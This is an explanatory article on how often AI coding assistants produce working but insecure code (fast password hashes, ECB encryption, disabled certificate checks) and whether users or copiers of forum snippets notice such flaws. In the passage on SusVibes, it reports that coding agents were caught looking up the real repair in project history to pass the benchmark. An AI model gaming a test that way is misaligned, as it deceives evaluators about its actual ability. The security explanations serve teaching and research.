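# Can users catch subtle security flaws in AI-written code?

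## How can code work and still be insecure?

AI coding assistants write source code from a request in ordinary language, or complete code a programmer has begun. The most popular one, GitHub Copilot, had over 20 million users by mid-2025, according to *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026). People who ask an assistant for code commonly run it, see that it does the job, and keep it. Running the code checks its functional correctness, meaning that it does what the task asked, but not whether it is secure. A program can do everything its owner intended and still have a vulnerability, or security flaw, which is a weakness that lets an attacker do something the owner did not intend. How often users would notice such flaws matters for the safety of the software and for oversight, the practice of having people check what an AI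 system produces and correct or reject it.

Running a program shows how it behaves on the inputs somebody tried, which are mostly those of an honest user, such as the right password, a normal document, or the real server. An attacker looks for a case nobody tried, and sometimes doesn't run the program but works on a stolen file or listens in on a network. The three flaws below are common in real software. Each takes a line or two of code and comes with an ordinary test that the code passes.

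### Passwords stored with a fast hash

A website has to check its users' passwords without keeping a readable list of them. It usually does this with a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string, called a hash, from which nobody can directly compute the input. The site stores the hash of each password. At each login, it hashes what the visitor typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

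Suppose the developer hashes passwords with MD5, an old and very fast hash function. The code passes a test that creates an account and checks that login accepts the right password and rejects a wrong one. The database also looks protected, because it holds 32 meaningless characters in place of each password.

The attack begins once somebody steals a copy of that database. The thief hashes guess after guess on a separate machine, where the site's limit on failed logins doesn't apply, and looks for matches. In *Cracked in under a minute* (2026), the security company Kaspersky reports testing this on 231 million different passwords from real leaks. If they were hashed with MD5, a single gaming graphics card would crack 48% of them within a minute and 60% within an hour. Kaspersky sells a password manager and has an interest in alarming results, but its speed of about 220 billion guesses a second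 matches a separate measurement by the firm Specops, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*. On the same card, bcrypt, a deliberately slow hash function, allowed only about 305,000 guesses a second. At that rate, an hour's worth of MD5 guesses would take about 82 years.

A reviewer who knows only that MD5 is bad might replace it with SHA-256, a newer hash function with a much better reputation. That slows a password thief by only a factor of eight, since the same card still made 27.7 billion guesses a second against SHA-256. In *Best practices for password hashing and storage*, a working draft for the body that writes internet standards, Whited (2026) rules out MD5 for storing passwords because it is obsolete and SHA-256 because its designers built it for speed.

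The developer in this example also left out the salt, a different random value for each user that the site mixes into the password before hashing and stores with the result. Without it, two people with the same password have the same hash, so attackers can use ready-made tables of common hashes on every site and test each guess against every account at once. Kaspersky notes that cracking a whole list then takes little longer than cracking one entry. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for a salt and for a hashing scheme with adjustable speed, set as slow as the server can handle. The only visible difference at login is a delay in the secure version, perhaps a quarter of a second by Whited's suggestion, which makes it look very slightly worse.

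### Encryption that repeats itself

AES, the standard cipher for keeping data secret, works on blocks of 16 bytes. To encrypt anything longer, a program needs a mode of operation, a rule for applying the cipher to successive blocks. The simplest is Electronic Codebook (ECB), which encrypts each block separately with the same key. The natural test is to encrypt a document, decrypt it and compare the result with the original. Code that uses ECB passes, but so would code that uses any other standard mode, because all of them are reversible, so passing the test doesn't show that the mode is secure.

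In ECB, equal blocks of text become equal blocks of ciphertext. If each salary in a payroll file fills exactly one block, an employee who obtains the encrypted file and knows one salary can identify everyone else who earns the same, without the key. Unless a separate mechanism protects the file against changes, the employee can also copy a director's encrypted salary over another entry, and the program will decrypt it without reporting an error. Mouha and Dworkin (2023), in *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, describe both weaknesses in general terms.

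Cryptographers define "keeping data secret" precisely with a game. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one of them, and has to say which. An advantage of 0 means the attacker does no better than a coin toss, and an advantage of 1 means the attacker is always right. ECB and CBC both pass the round-trip test, but they differ greatly in this game. Against ECB, an attacker can get an advantage of 1 with two-block messages. One message repeats a block and the other does not, so the attacker only has to check whether the ciphertext repeats a block. For CBC, an older mode, used with a random starting value, Mouha and Dworkin show that the attacker's advantage, beyond any weakness in AES itself, is at most σ²/2¹²⁸ after σ blocks. This bound stops guaranteeing anything only at about 2⁶⁴ blocks, or 256 exbibytes of data under one key, though prudent users change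 the key long before then.

The starting value is an initialisation vector, an extra input that changes with each message so that the same text encrypts differently each time. ECB doesn't use one, which makes it the easiest mode to program. Mouha and Dworkin are not surprised that ECB is behind many published vulnerabilities, including some in the build server Jenkins and the video-calling service Zoom. According to *To Fix or Not to Fix* (2022), Zoom used ECB until May 2020.

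ECB is safe for some purposes, such as when a card reader checks that an identity card is genuine by having the card encrypt a single block that the reader never uses again. The same line of code can therefore be a flaw in one program and harmless in another, so a reviewer has to know what the data are for. In a draft of *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, Barker and Roginsky (2024) proposed that NIST retire ECB for keeping data confidential.

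### A connection that accepts any certificate

The TLS protocol, formerly SSL, protects traffic between a program and a server. Encryption achieves little if the server is an impostor, so the server first presents a certificate, a signed statement from a recognised authority that a particular key belongs to a particular name. The program should check that a chain of signatures leads from the certificate to an authority it trusts. It should then perform hostname verification, which compares the name on the certificate with the name of the intended server.

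With both checks removed, the program still connects to the real server, encrypts the traffic and gets the right answer, because the real server has a genuine certificate with the right name on it.

The attacker must be on the path between the program and the server, for example by running a malicious Wi-Fi access point. The attacker diverts the connection and presents a different certificate. The program accepts it and sends the user's password, properly encrypted, to the attacker, who can pass the traffic on to the real server so that nothing seems wrong. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) showed that this man-in-the-middle attack worked against Chase's banking app for Android and against the libraries that online shops used to send payment details to Amazon and PayPal. The researchers stole no keys and forged no certificates. One certificate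 they presented was valid but had been issued to a different domain, AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us.

Georgiev and colleagues thought that proper testing during development should have caught most of the flaws they found. A test can expose this flaw, but it has to give the program a bad certificate and confirm that the connection fails. A developer has to think of the attack before writing that test, and a developer who has thought of it needs to do little more to write the check itself.

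### Flaws that show themselves

Most everyday programming errors are much easier to notice. The program crashes, an invoice has the wrong total, or a document decrypts to gibberish. Some mistakes in security code are just as obvious. If a login page rejects correct passwords, or a program rejects the real server's certificate, honest users will complain the same day.

By contrast, a check that lets too much through draws no complaints until someone is harmed. This is a silent failure, in which a protection is missing or broken but nothing visibly goes wrong. From here on, "subtle flaw" means a vulnerability that, like all three examples, leaves the program's normal behaviour unchanged, so running the program does not reveal it.

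Trying to remove a visible error can create a hidden one. A developer who gets a certificate error on a test machine can make it disappear by turning off certificate validation, and the program then runs, but insecurely. Georgiev and colleagues saw developers disable validation for testing and others introduce new vulnerabilities while trying to repair validation.

### Why security libraries invite misuse

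Few programmers write their own encryption; most call a library through its API, the set of ready-made functions it offers. API misuse means calling a security library with code that runs but breaks the conditions its protection depends on. *To Fix or Not to Fix* looked at 936 Java projects, and an automatic checker reported at least one misuse in 88% of the 210 that used a cryptographic API. The paper stresses that such checkers raise false alarms, so the true share is probably lower. *How Usable are Rust Cryptography APIs?* (2018) cites an analysis of 269 published vulnerabilities, most of which came from applications misusing a correctly built library.

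Lack of training is part of the problem. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) cites earlier research that identifies the main obstacles as poor documentation, limited knowledge of cryptography, and bad API design. cURL, a widely used library for transferring data, is an example of the design problem. In 2012, its setting for hostname verification took a number, and the safe value was 2. Amazon's programmers set it to "true", the obvious way to turn something on. The library interpreted that as 1, which removed the protection without warning.

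Insecure defaults cause similar problems. A Java programmer who asks for "AES" without naming a mode gets ECB, an insecure mode, from the usual provider. *GitHub Considered Harmful?* (2022) found some misuse in 59.7% of the sequences of cryptographic calls it examined from public code. Insecure defaults were the second most common type, mostly because the mode was left unstated. In the Python projects that *Python Crypto Misuses in the Wild* (2021) examined, every programmer who used ECB had specified it explicitly. A reader might notice "ECB" in that Python code, but it doesn't appear in Java code that relies on the default.

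*FluentCrypto* (2021) summarises design principles, proposed by the security researchers Green and Smith, that would prevent much of this problem. Defaults should be safe, and incorrect use should cause a visible error. The libraries in these examples do not follow the second principle, which would let ordinary testing catch failures that are now silent.

Java's TLS library is another example, because some of its interfaces leave hostname verification to the programmer. Mousavi and colleagues asked 44 professional developers to write a secure connection with it, half of them using Copilot, which then ran on the older model GPT-4o. All 44 solutions worked, but none verified the hostname.

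### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Research on insecure code reports many percentages, and they answer different questions.

| Question | What researchers count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| How often is code flawed? | Pieces of code with a vulnerability | All pieces examined |
| How often does flawed code end up in finished software? | Programs that contain it | All programs examined |
| How often does the author believe the code is secure? | Authors who say so | All authors asked |
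| How often does someone who looks find the flaw? | People who recognise that the code is insecure | All people shown flawed code |

Only the last of these is a detection rate. Researchers measure it less often than the others because they need a known flaw and people willing to look for it.

One study can give very different answers to the first two questions. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) collected 4,019 security-related snippets (short pieces of ready-to-use code) from the programming forum Stack Overflow and classed 1,161 of them, under a third, as insecure. Yet 97.9% of the Android apps that contained any of the snippets contained at least one insecure one. An app can contain several snippets, and a single insecure one puts it in the 97.9%. We can't tell from either figure whether any developer examined the code and missed the problem,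 since many may never have looked.

The first number also depends on what researchers count as secure. Fischer and colleagues counted MD5 as insecure for storing credentials and anything stronger than SHA-1 as secure, which included SHA-256. SHA-256 would fail for stored passwords under Whited's 2026 draft.

An author's confidence in their code is closer to detection, but it doesn't measure whether they can find flaws. The developers in the study by Mousavi and colleagues knew in advance that the researchers would judge their code for security. Afterwards, only four of the 44 disagreed with the statement that they had solved the TLS task securely. That 9% is not a detection rate, because nobody had asked them to search code for flaws, and people can doubt their own work without having found anything wrong with it. Since every solution was insecure, the study cannot show whether those four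 had spotted a problem or were just modest. Separating the two requires a group that also judges secure code, so that researchers can measure the false alarm rate, which is the share of people who call secure code insecure. The detection rate alone can't distinguish a skilled reviewer from one who rejects everything.

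## How often does AI-written code contain such flaws?

When researchers give AI models tasks that are easy to solve insecurely, without mentioning security, about 40% to 90% of the resulting code has the flaw they are looking for. Scans of AI-written files in public repositories find a flaw in only about one file in eight. The two kinds of study examine different code with different tools, and neither measures how often an ordinary user would get flawed code.

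### How a security benchmark scores code

A security benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks, each with at least one solution that works but is insecure. One task might be to store a new user's password and check it at login. The model gets a description of what the code should do, usually without any mention of security. Researchers then run a functional test, which creates an account and tries to log in, and a security test, which looks for the flaw the task was designed to elicit, such as a password stored as an MD5 hash.

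According to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), the security test can be either static (comparing the source code with known insecure patterns) or dynamic (running the code on an attacker's inputs). A program that does nothing can pass the security test, so stricter benchmarks count only answers that also pass a test of whether the code works.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, 90 of its answers work, and 30 both work and avoid the flaw. Its score is 30%. *SecureVibe* (2026) calls the 60-point difference between the 90% and 30% pass rates the security gap. A user who runs the code will throw away the ten answers that fail, and 60 of the remaining 90, or two-thirds, are flawed. The share of working code that is flawed matters most for human checking, but many studies don't report it.

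### Veracode's 80 tasks

Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has repeated the same test since July 2025 and describes the method in its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). In each task, the model receives a single function with a piece missing and a comment describing what the piece should do. The 80 tasks cover four flaws in four programming languages, with five tasks for each combination. Veracode judges the answers with its own scanner. The company checks that the code compiles but not that it works. It inspected a small sample by hand and found that models very rarely avoided a flaw by leaving out the requested function.

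In July 2026, the 11 models in the test wrote secure code on 56% of the tasks on average and introduced a flaw in the other 44%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, at 68%. Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62% in October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%, so each still introduced a flaw in 27% of the tasks.

The averages hide very large differences between flaws, as an independent blogger's check of the October results shows (Vonk, 2026, *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*).

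| Flaw | What goes wrong | Secure in July 2026 | Secure in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The code uses a broken or risky algorithm | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | Text from a user runs as a database command | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | Text from a user runs as a script in someone else's browser | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | Text from a user creates false entries in the program's log | 12% | 12.6% |

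The average would be about 85% with only the cryptography and SQL tasks, and about 14% with only the tasks for the other two flaws. The overall average therefore depends on Veracode's choice of flaws as much as on the models.

Veracode attributes the split to what a model has to know. The safe way to build a database query is the same for any data, so a model can learn it as a pattern. To prevent cross-site scripting, a model has to know whether a piece of text came from a user, which may not be clear from a single function. Veracode calls this a limitation of the models' architecture. Some of it is surely a limitation of the test, since a human programmer who saw only that function couldn't tell either, and another part of a real program might already have cleaned the text.

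Vonk also noticed that the four October rates average 50.4%, far below the headline 62%, and could not find out why. The July report has a similar mismatch. Its 56% is the average of the 11 new models' scores, but its breakdowns seem to cover all of the more than 100 models Veracode has tested over the years. If so, the table understates what the newest models can do. 18 new models would need to write secure code for about a third of the cross-site scripting tasks to raise an average over 100 older models from 15% to 18%. The same calculation for log injection gives only about 14%.

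### Tasks inside real projects

Completing one function is a small job by current standards. In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report tested four models (Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8) on 200 tasks from two published benchmarks. CyberSecEval uses short pieces of code, while SusVibes has the model add a feature to a real open-source project at a point where the project once had a vulnerability. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 83% to 95% of the models' answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and were free of the intended flaw.

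Checkmarx's *The Weather Report*, the funder's summary, gives the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code, not of all answers. Somewhere between 57% and 75% of the working code was flawed by Lagonsin's account, and between 64% and 76% by the funder's. On either account, most of the code that a user would have kept was insecure. Checkmarx, which sells security testing, initiated and paid for the study, though it states that Kabanov's organisation controlled the choice of models, the design and the conclusions.

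University researchers who don't sell a scanner got even worse results from an older model. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from 100 projects. The model Claude 4 Sonnet solved 11.8% of them correctly and securely using SWE-Agent, a coding agent (a program that lets a model plan, edit files and run commands by itself). Of the agents' solutions that passed the functional tests, 79.3% were insecure.

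The security company Endor Labs reran the SusVibes benchmark on newer agents in early 2026. Its *Is AI coding safe?* (2026) reports that 84.4% of Claude Opus 4.6's solutions worked and 7.8% were secure, while GPT-5.4 did worse on working code (62.6%) but better on security (17.3%). Endor Labs also caught agents looking up the real repair in the project's history, so it added a check to correct for this cheating. SusVibes scores from different groups may not be comparable if only some of them made this correction.

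Tests of whole programs often report how many have at least one flaw, or how many flaws each has. Both numbers grow with the length of the program and the number of things the researchers look for. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) found vulnerabilities in every automation script that three AI platforms wrote in response to realistic requests from non-experts. *AI generated code found to produce predictable weaknesses* (Bushell-Embling, 2026) reports that Secure Code Warrior, which sells training in secure coding, examined 1,760 complete codebases by 16 models and found an average of 15 confirmed vulnerabilities in each, 4.3 of them severe. These results suggest that a user who asks for a whole program should expect some flaw in it, but they don't measure how likely any particular line is to be wrong.

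### Code that uses security libraries

Before the Copilot experiment described in the previous section, Mousavi and colleagues gave ChatGPT 48 Java tasks that required a security library. About 70% of the outputs misused the library, far more than the 13% flaw rate Veracode found for cryptography.

The models have improved since the ChatGPT study, but the two figures also measure different things. Veracode's figure measures only whether the model picks a broken or risky algorithm. A program can use a good algorithm and still accept any certificate, and none of Veracode's four flaws covers that mistake. The programming language matters too, as models wrote secure Java code on only 30% of tasks across all four flaws, against 57% to 63% for the other languages. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) suggests that Java scores lower because models learned from large amounts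 of old Java code, although the company hasn't tested this explanation.

For current models, the overall rate of API misuse with security libraries is probably between 13% and 70%. The newer figure covers the kind of mistake that models can most easily learn to avoid.

### Does it help to ask for secure code?

In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) tested the effect of adding security requirements to prompts for complete web applications. Andročec wrote 100 specifications and had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, each build every application twice, once with each of two prompts. The first prompt contained only the specification and a neutral request for a runnable program, and the second added only a paragraph of security requirements. Several scanners then examined all 400 applications.

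With the security paragraph, the scanners reported 13 to 14 findings per application for both agents, about a third fewer than the roughly 20 they reported without it. Serious findings in the code that the agents wrote themselves fell from 103 to 54 across 200 applications. Most of the improvement was in problems that an agent can fix once for a whole application, such as missing security headers and unsafe cookie settings.

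The security paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside libraries that the applications used directly, from about three to more than six. Serious warnings about known vulnerabilities in libraries rose from 198 to 344, about in line with the number of libraries. To follow the instruction, agents had installed a package for bcrypt, the slow password hash from the previous section, and some of the warnings concerned the tools needed to build that package, not the hash itself. Some agents chose an equivalent package without those tools. A user reading the application's own code would see correct password hashing with either package.

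Andročec's paragraph was also quite specific. It named bcrypt and Argon2, called for parameterised queries to prevent SQL injection, and listed the cookie settings. A non-expert could paste it in but probably couldn't write it. Vaguer requests have helped less. In Kabanov's study, telling models to follow security best practice raised the share of secure, working answers by only one to eight percentage points on tasks in existing projects. Asking them to reason harder did not improve security, and it halved the number of working solutions.

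Kabanov got a larger improvement by having the model list possible attacks before writing the code, which raised the share to 43–49%. A separate security review by the model afterwards raised it to 47–56%, but used four to five times as much computing. In several cases, a model's plan named the right defence but its code left it out. Missing knowledge therefore can't be the whole problem, and a user who reads a sensible plan can't assume that the code follows it.

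### What scanners get wrong

Most of these figures depend on automatic scanners, which miss flaws that match none of their rules. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* gives an example from the benchmark SecurityEval. CodeQL, a widely used scanner, found the intended flaw in 18% of code samples written by GitHub Copilot. When the benchmark's creators read the same samples, they found it in 74%. The detector in CyberSecEval did better, catching 79% of the flaws that people had labelled.

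Scanners also report problems that aren't there. Andročec set aside 832 of 7,553 findings as likely false alarms and did not confirm that an attacker could exploit any of the rest, so the 20 findings per application can't be counted as 20 exploitable flaws. They can still be used to compare the two prompts, because the same scanners examined both sets of applications.

Dynamic tests avoid some of this uncertainty because they show that an attack succeeds. Andročec reports that roughly half of the working programs in BaxBench, a benchmark of complete server programs, were open to attack. So oversensitive scanners do not fully explain high flaw rates.

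### Everyday code and human code

The choice of tasks is a bigger reason for caution. In the best-known early result, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of Copilot's code was vulnerable. According to Andročec, they built 89 scenarios around a list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, and the 40% is the share of the 1,689 resulting programs that were vulnerable. Much everyday code, such as code that sorts a list or draws a chart, has nothing to do with security, so the 40% is not an estimate of the share of all Copilot suggestions that were unsafe.

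Code from public repositories is closer to what people really use. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) ran CodeQL on 7,703 files from the code-hosting site GitHub that had comments crediting an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT". They found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of the files. Python had the highest rate of flawed files, at 16% to 18.5%, and JavaScript had about half that rate. In an earlier repository study cited by Andročec, Fu and colleagues found weaknesses in 29.5% of Copilot's Python snippets and 24.2% of its JavaScript snippets.

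Schreiber and Tippe found a flaw in 12% of files, but the true rate could be higher or lower. They scanned the files with CodeQL, which missed most of the flaws in SecurityEval and may have missed some here. Its miss rate on SecurityEval can't be used to correct the 12%, because SecurityEval contains only tasks that invite a flaw. The scan also included checks for code quality, so some of the flaws it found may have little to do with attacks. Developers had already chosen to keep these files and may have corrected them, so the 12% isn't the rate for raw AI output. The files date from February 2024 or earlier, and people who credit ChatGPT in a comment may not be typical users.

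People also write plenty of insecure code, as the Stack Overflow snippets and Java projects in the previous section showed, so a fair comparison needs people and models to do the same task. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected human-written functions from open-source projects and had three families of AI models write each function from its description. They compared 787,562 pairs. In Python and Java, scanners reported more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI versions. In C, the human versions had more of the most serious problems, which involved memory-handling mistakes.

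The AI versions were about half as long, so they had fewer lines that could contain flaws. The AI may also have lacked context that the human programmers had. Still, the comparison shows that AI code is not uniformly worse, and it suggests that reviewers who know the usual human mistakes may have to look for different ones.

### Are newer models improving?

AI models have improved a lot at writing code that works, but much less at making it secure. In Kabanov's study, an earlier generation of models solved 44% to 61% of tasks correctly, while newer ones solved 83% to 95%. Veracode's average security rate was 55% in both its first report and spring 2026, 56% in July and 62% in October.

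The October rise is the first clear one in the series, but it comes from comparing 18 models with a different set of 11, as Vonk points out. Some of it may come from the choice of models. The record is also a smaller improvement than Veracode's announcement suggests. The company gave the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, so the best score rose by one point.

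Better results on hard tasks seem possible. *SecureVibe* trained models specifically to write secure code, and they also improved on benchmarks outside the training. On SusVibes, their security gap was smaller than that of the more powerful GPT-5.6 Sol, and their general coding ability did not suffer. However, a model can also have a small gap because it solves few tasks, so the gap should be read together with the share of working code.

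If a model gets better at coding but not at security, users can have more flawed code to catch. When a model solves half of its tasks and two thirds of its working answers have security flaws, a user gets about 33 working but flawed answers per 100 requests. If the model solves 90% of its tasks and the proportion of flawed answers stays the same, the user gets 60.

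## How did insecure snippets spread from forums, and why did the people who copied them not notice?

Before AI assistants, a programmer who needed a few lines of security code usually searched the web and often ended up on Stack Overflow. Many of the snippets there worked but were insecure, and researchers later found the same code in large numbers of apps and open-source projects. Most of the programmers they interviewed had not thought about security when they copied the code. Others had thought about it but couldn't tell whether the code was secure, or believed the flaw did no harm in their project. None of these studies measured how often readers catch flaws, because they started from copied code and so missed anyone who noticed a flaw and didn't copy the snippet.

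### From Stack Overflow into Android apps

In the largest of these studies, Fischer and colleagues found an insecure snippet in 97.9% of the Android apps that contained any security code from the forum. They reached that figure in four steps.

They first downloaded all of Stack Overflow in March 2016, about 29 million posts, and picked out the ones about Android. From these they took every snippet that called a library for encryption, secure connections, certificates or access control. That gave them 4,019 snippets, 3,834 of them distinct. Most came from questions rather than answers.

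Two reviewers then read the 1,360 distinct snippets from answers and labelled each one secure or insecure, with a third reviewer to settle disagreements. They labelled a snippet insecure only if it was plainly so, for example if it used ECB, contained a fixed encryption key or accepted any certificate. If the security depended on a value that the developer had to fill in, they labelled the snippet secure. They labelled 420 snippets insecure.

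They trained a classifier on these labels to judge the snippets from questions. Its input was only the words and symbols in each snippet, not what the code did. In its best test round, it caught 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones, so it probably missed more insecure snippets than it wrongly flagged. In total, 1,161 of the distinct snippets, or 30%, were insecure.

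The last step was to look for the snippets in 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play, the Android app store. Apps come as compiled programs, not readable source code. Fischer and colleagues therefore converted both snippets and apps into graphs that show which instructions use data from which others, so a copy stays recognisable after someone renames the variables. They counted the features of each type in the two graphs and calculated

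similarity = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ max(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the number of features of type i in the snippet and yᵢ the number in the app's code. If the snippet has 20 features and the app has the same 20 plus one more, the similarity is 20/21, or about 0.95. A match required at least 0.91. Fixed values, such as the name of a cipher or a key, had to be exactly the same.

Security snippets from the forum appeared in 200,672 apps, 15.4% of the total. Insecure ones appeared in 196,403 apps, including 4,243 finance apps and 2,000 medical apps.

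A single snippet, an empty TrustManager, accounts for most of this. In Java, a TrustManager checks a server's certificate, and an empty one accepts any certificate, like the third example at the start. This snippet was in 180,388 apps, while all the other insecure snippets together were in 43,941. About 152,000 apps, or 78% of those with an insecure snippet, had no other insecure snippet.

The results look very different from one kind of code to another.

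| Kind of code | Apps with an insecure snippet | Apps with a secure snippet |
|---|---|---|
| TLS connections | 183,268 | 441 |
| Encryption with a shared key, such as AES | 21,239 | 19,452 |
| Random numbers | 8,228 | 4,100 |
| Encryption with public and private keys | 114 | 698 |
| Hash functions | 14 | 4,012 |

Secure and insecure AES-type snippets were about equally common in apps, and almost all the hashing snippets were secure. The 97.9% figure comes mostly from insecure TLS snippets, most of which switched off a check in the same way.

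It is also uncertain how many developers copied that snippet from Stack Overflow. An empty TrustManager has no instructions to compare, so Fischer and colleagues recognised it by the names of its three methods. Java prescribes those names, so a developer who wrote an empty TrustManager independently would match too. Most matches were with code from questions (198,347 apps, against 40,786 for answers), and people who ask a question often post code they already have. Some of that code may have come from apps, or the apps and the forum posts may share another source. An app also contains any libraries its developer added, so one library author's decision could show up in thousands of apps. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove where the code came from, but they think Stack Overflow is very likely, partly because snippets with more views were in more apps.

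### Why 97.9% doesn't show how many people missed the flaw

Suppose 1,000 developers read the empty TrustManager snippet, 900 recognise the problem and don't copy it, and 100 paste it into an app, for a detection rate of 90%. A search of Google Play would find 100 apps containing the insecure snippet. The result would be the same if only 100 developers had read the snippet and none had noticed the problem.

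The matching method also misses developers who noticed a flaw and corrected it. Fixed values had to be identical, so a developer who copied an ECB snippet and then changed the mode to a safe one would no longer match it. Some developers who were counted may have known their code was insecure, such as those who switched off certificate checks for testing and forgot to switch them back on. The figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many people noticed.

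### C++ snippets on GitHub

In *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) learned a little more about the people who copied code, because they could see whether projects had repaired it. They looked at 1,325 answers that contained C++ code and had a link from at least one file on GitHub. The answers averaged more than 95,000 views.

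Three reviewers, who had all passed a graduate course in secure C++ programming, read 2,056 distinct snippets from these answers. In 868 hours, they found 99 vulnerable snippets, about 5% of the total, in 69 answers. That is far below the 30% in the Android study, which isn't surprising, since the Android snippets all used security libraries and these do all kinds of jobs. The most common label, "bad coding practices", covers signs of careless work that an attacker can't necessarily exploit.

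The reviewers often disagreed. Before they discussed their results, their agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were trained and knew they were looking for flaws. An ordinary developer who wants to read a file or generate a random string has no such training and isn't looking for flaws.

GitHub had 2,859 files that linked to the 69 vulnerable answers. A file can link to an answer without containing its flawed lines, so Verdi and colleagues searched the files for telltale sequences of code. When they checked this method by hand, it was correct about 79% of the time. It identified 287 files, and developers had corrected the flaw in 34 of them, or 12%. One developer had added a check that the program doesn't read past the end of its data, with a comment explaining it.

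This 12% is closer to a detection rate than anything in the Android study, but it leaves out everyone who rejected the snippet and counts any flaw left in place as unnoticed. Verdi and colleagues reported the flaws to the developers in 174 messages and received 15 replies. None of the developers who replied disputed that the code was vulnerable, but only two said they had fixed it. Eight kept it, saying their program would never be exposed online. In a Stack Overflow (2019) article about the study, Foutse Khomh, one of the researchers, wondered whether developers scrutinise such code or "all just use the code off the shelf". The replies suggest that some would use it even after scrutinising it.

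Stack Overflow users sometimes repair vulnerabilities by editing old answers, but these edits come too late for people who have already copied the code. Jallow (2025), in *Impact of Knowledge-Sharing Platforms on Software Security and Academic Research*, analysed more than 11,000 GitHub projects and found thousands of snippets that had since been updated on the forum but not in the projects. Some of the missed updates were critical security fixes. Jallow also repeated six earlier studies of Stack Overflow on newer data, including the one by Fischer and colleagues, and got significantly different results, so the percentages in this field describe the forum only at the time each study's data was collected.

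### Does the source of the code matter?

Tracing copied snippets can't show that the forum made anyone's code worse, because developers who rely on Stack Overflow may be less experienced and might have written insecure code anyway. To test whether the forum has an effect, researchers have to assign each developer a source to use.

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment they first published in 2016. They gave 54 Android developers, both students and professionals, an unfinished app and four security-related tasks. One group could consult only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, a third only books, and the fourth anything. The Stack Overflow group wrote the most working code but also the least secure code. The documentation group wrote more secure code, but less of it worked. In a later paper, Acar, Stransky and colleagues report that the book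 group also wrote more secure code than the people who searched the web.

Since the groups differed only in their sources, the forum itself affected the results. A developer who judged a source by whether it helped complete the task would have preferred Stack Overflow, and running the code would have confirmed that choice.

### The reasons copiers gave

In *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums* (2019), Bai, Akgul and Mazurek asked developers who had copied insecure code what they were thinking when they did so. They chose eight well-known errors in cryptographic code and looked for popular Stack Overflow answers that contained them. They then searched GitHub for projects with matching code and wrote to the developers who had edited the files.

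| Error in the snippet | What an attacker gains | Developers surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random number generator instead of a secure one | Better guesses at the "random" values | 7 |
| ECB mode | Patterns in the encrypted data | 11 |
| Fixed starting value in CBC mode | Better guesses at the text | 29 |
| Encryption key written into the code | The key, for anyone who sees the code | 7 |
| The same salt every time | Guesses prepared in advance | 6 |
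| Fewer than 1,000 rounds of processing when a password protects the data | Faster password guessing | 73 |
| Random number generator started from a fixed value | A predictable sequence | 0 |
| Random number generator started from a guessable value, such as the time | A good chance of predicting the sequence | 0 |

All eight are subtle flaws.

Bai and colleagues sent about 2,250 invitations, which mentioned code reuse but not security. They received 133 completed surveys, a response rate of about 6%, and interviewed 15 of the respondents. The survey respondents had an average of nine years' experience, and 83% had worked as software developers in the past year. On average, they rated their knowledge of computer security in the middle of a five-point scale.

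In each interview, the researchers showed the developer the suspect code, explained the flaw and asked how it had got there. None of the 15 developers had heard about the flaw before. Their explanations overlapped, and several people gave more than one.

The most common cause, given by eight of the 15, was that security had not been a priority. Twelve had used online forums for the project, and eight of those 12 had not considered security at all when they decided to use the code. The survey found the same attitude outside security. Of the 104 people who explained how they judge code from forums, 20 cared only whether it worked, including one who wrote, "I try them out, if they work, I use them."

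Others lacked the knowledge to check the code. Four interviewees blamed the flaw on this lack of knowledge, and eight said it would stop them from using security code correctly in general. Reading more doesn't entirely solve the problem, because someone who can't judge the code may not be able to judge an article about it either. One interviewee said the skill is knowing which search results to believe.

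Some developers did check the code and trusted the result. In the survey, 36 people described how they test the security of forum code. Nineteen tried to understand how it worked, and seven wrote tests or tried to break it, but code with any of the errors in the table would pass an ordinary test. Four reasoned that simpler code is more secure, a rule that can favor insecure code. An empty TrustManager is the simplest one possible, and Fischer and colleagues found encryption snippets of under five lines that were insecure because they relied on Java's default mode.

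Five interviewees said they would need someone to review their code for security, and two wanted to hand such code over to other developers entirely. If a snippet's author assumes that users will adapt it safely, and the users assume that a reviewer will check it, it's possible that nobody checks whether it is secure.

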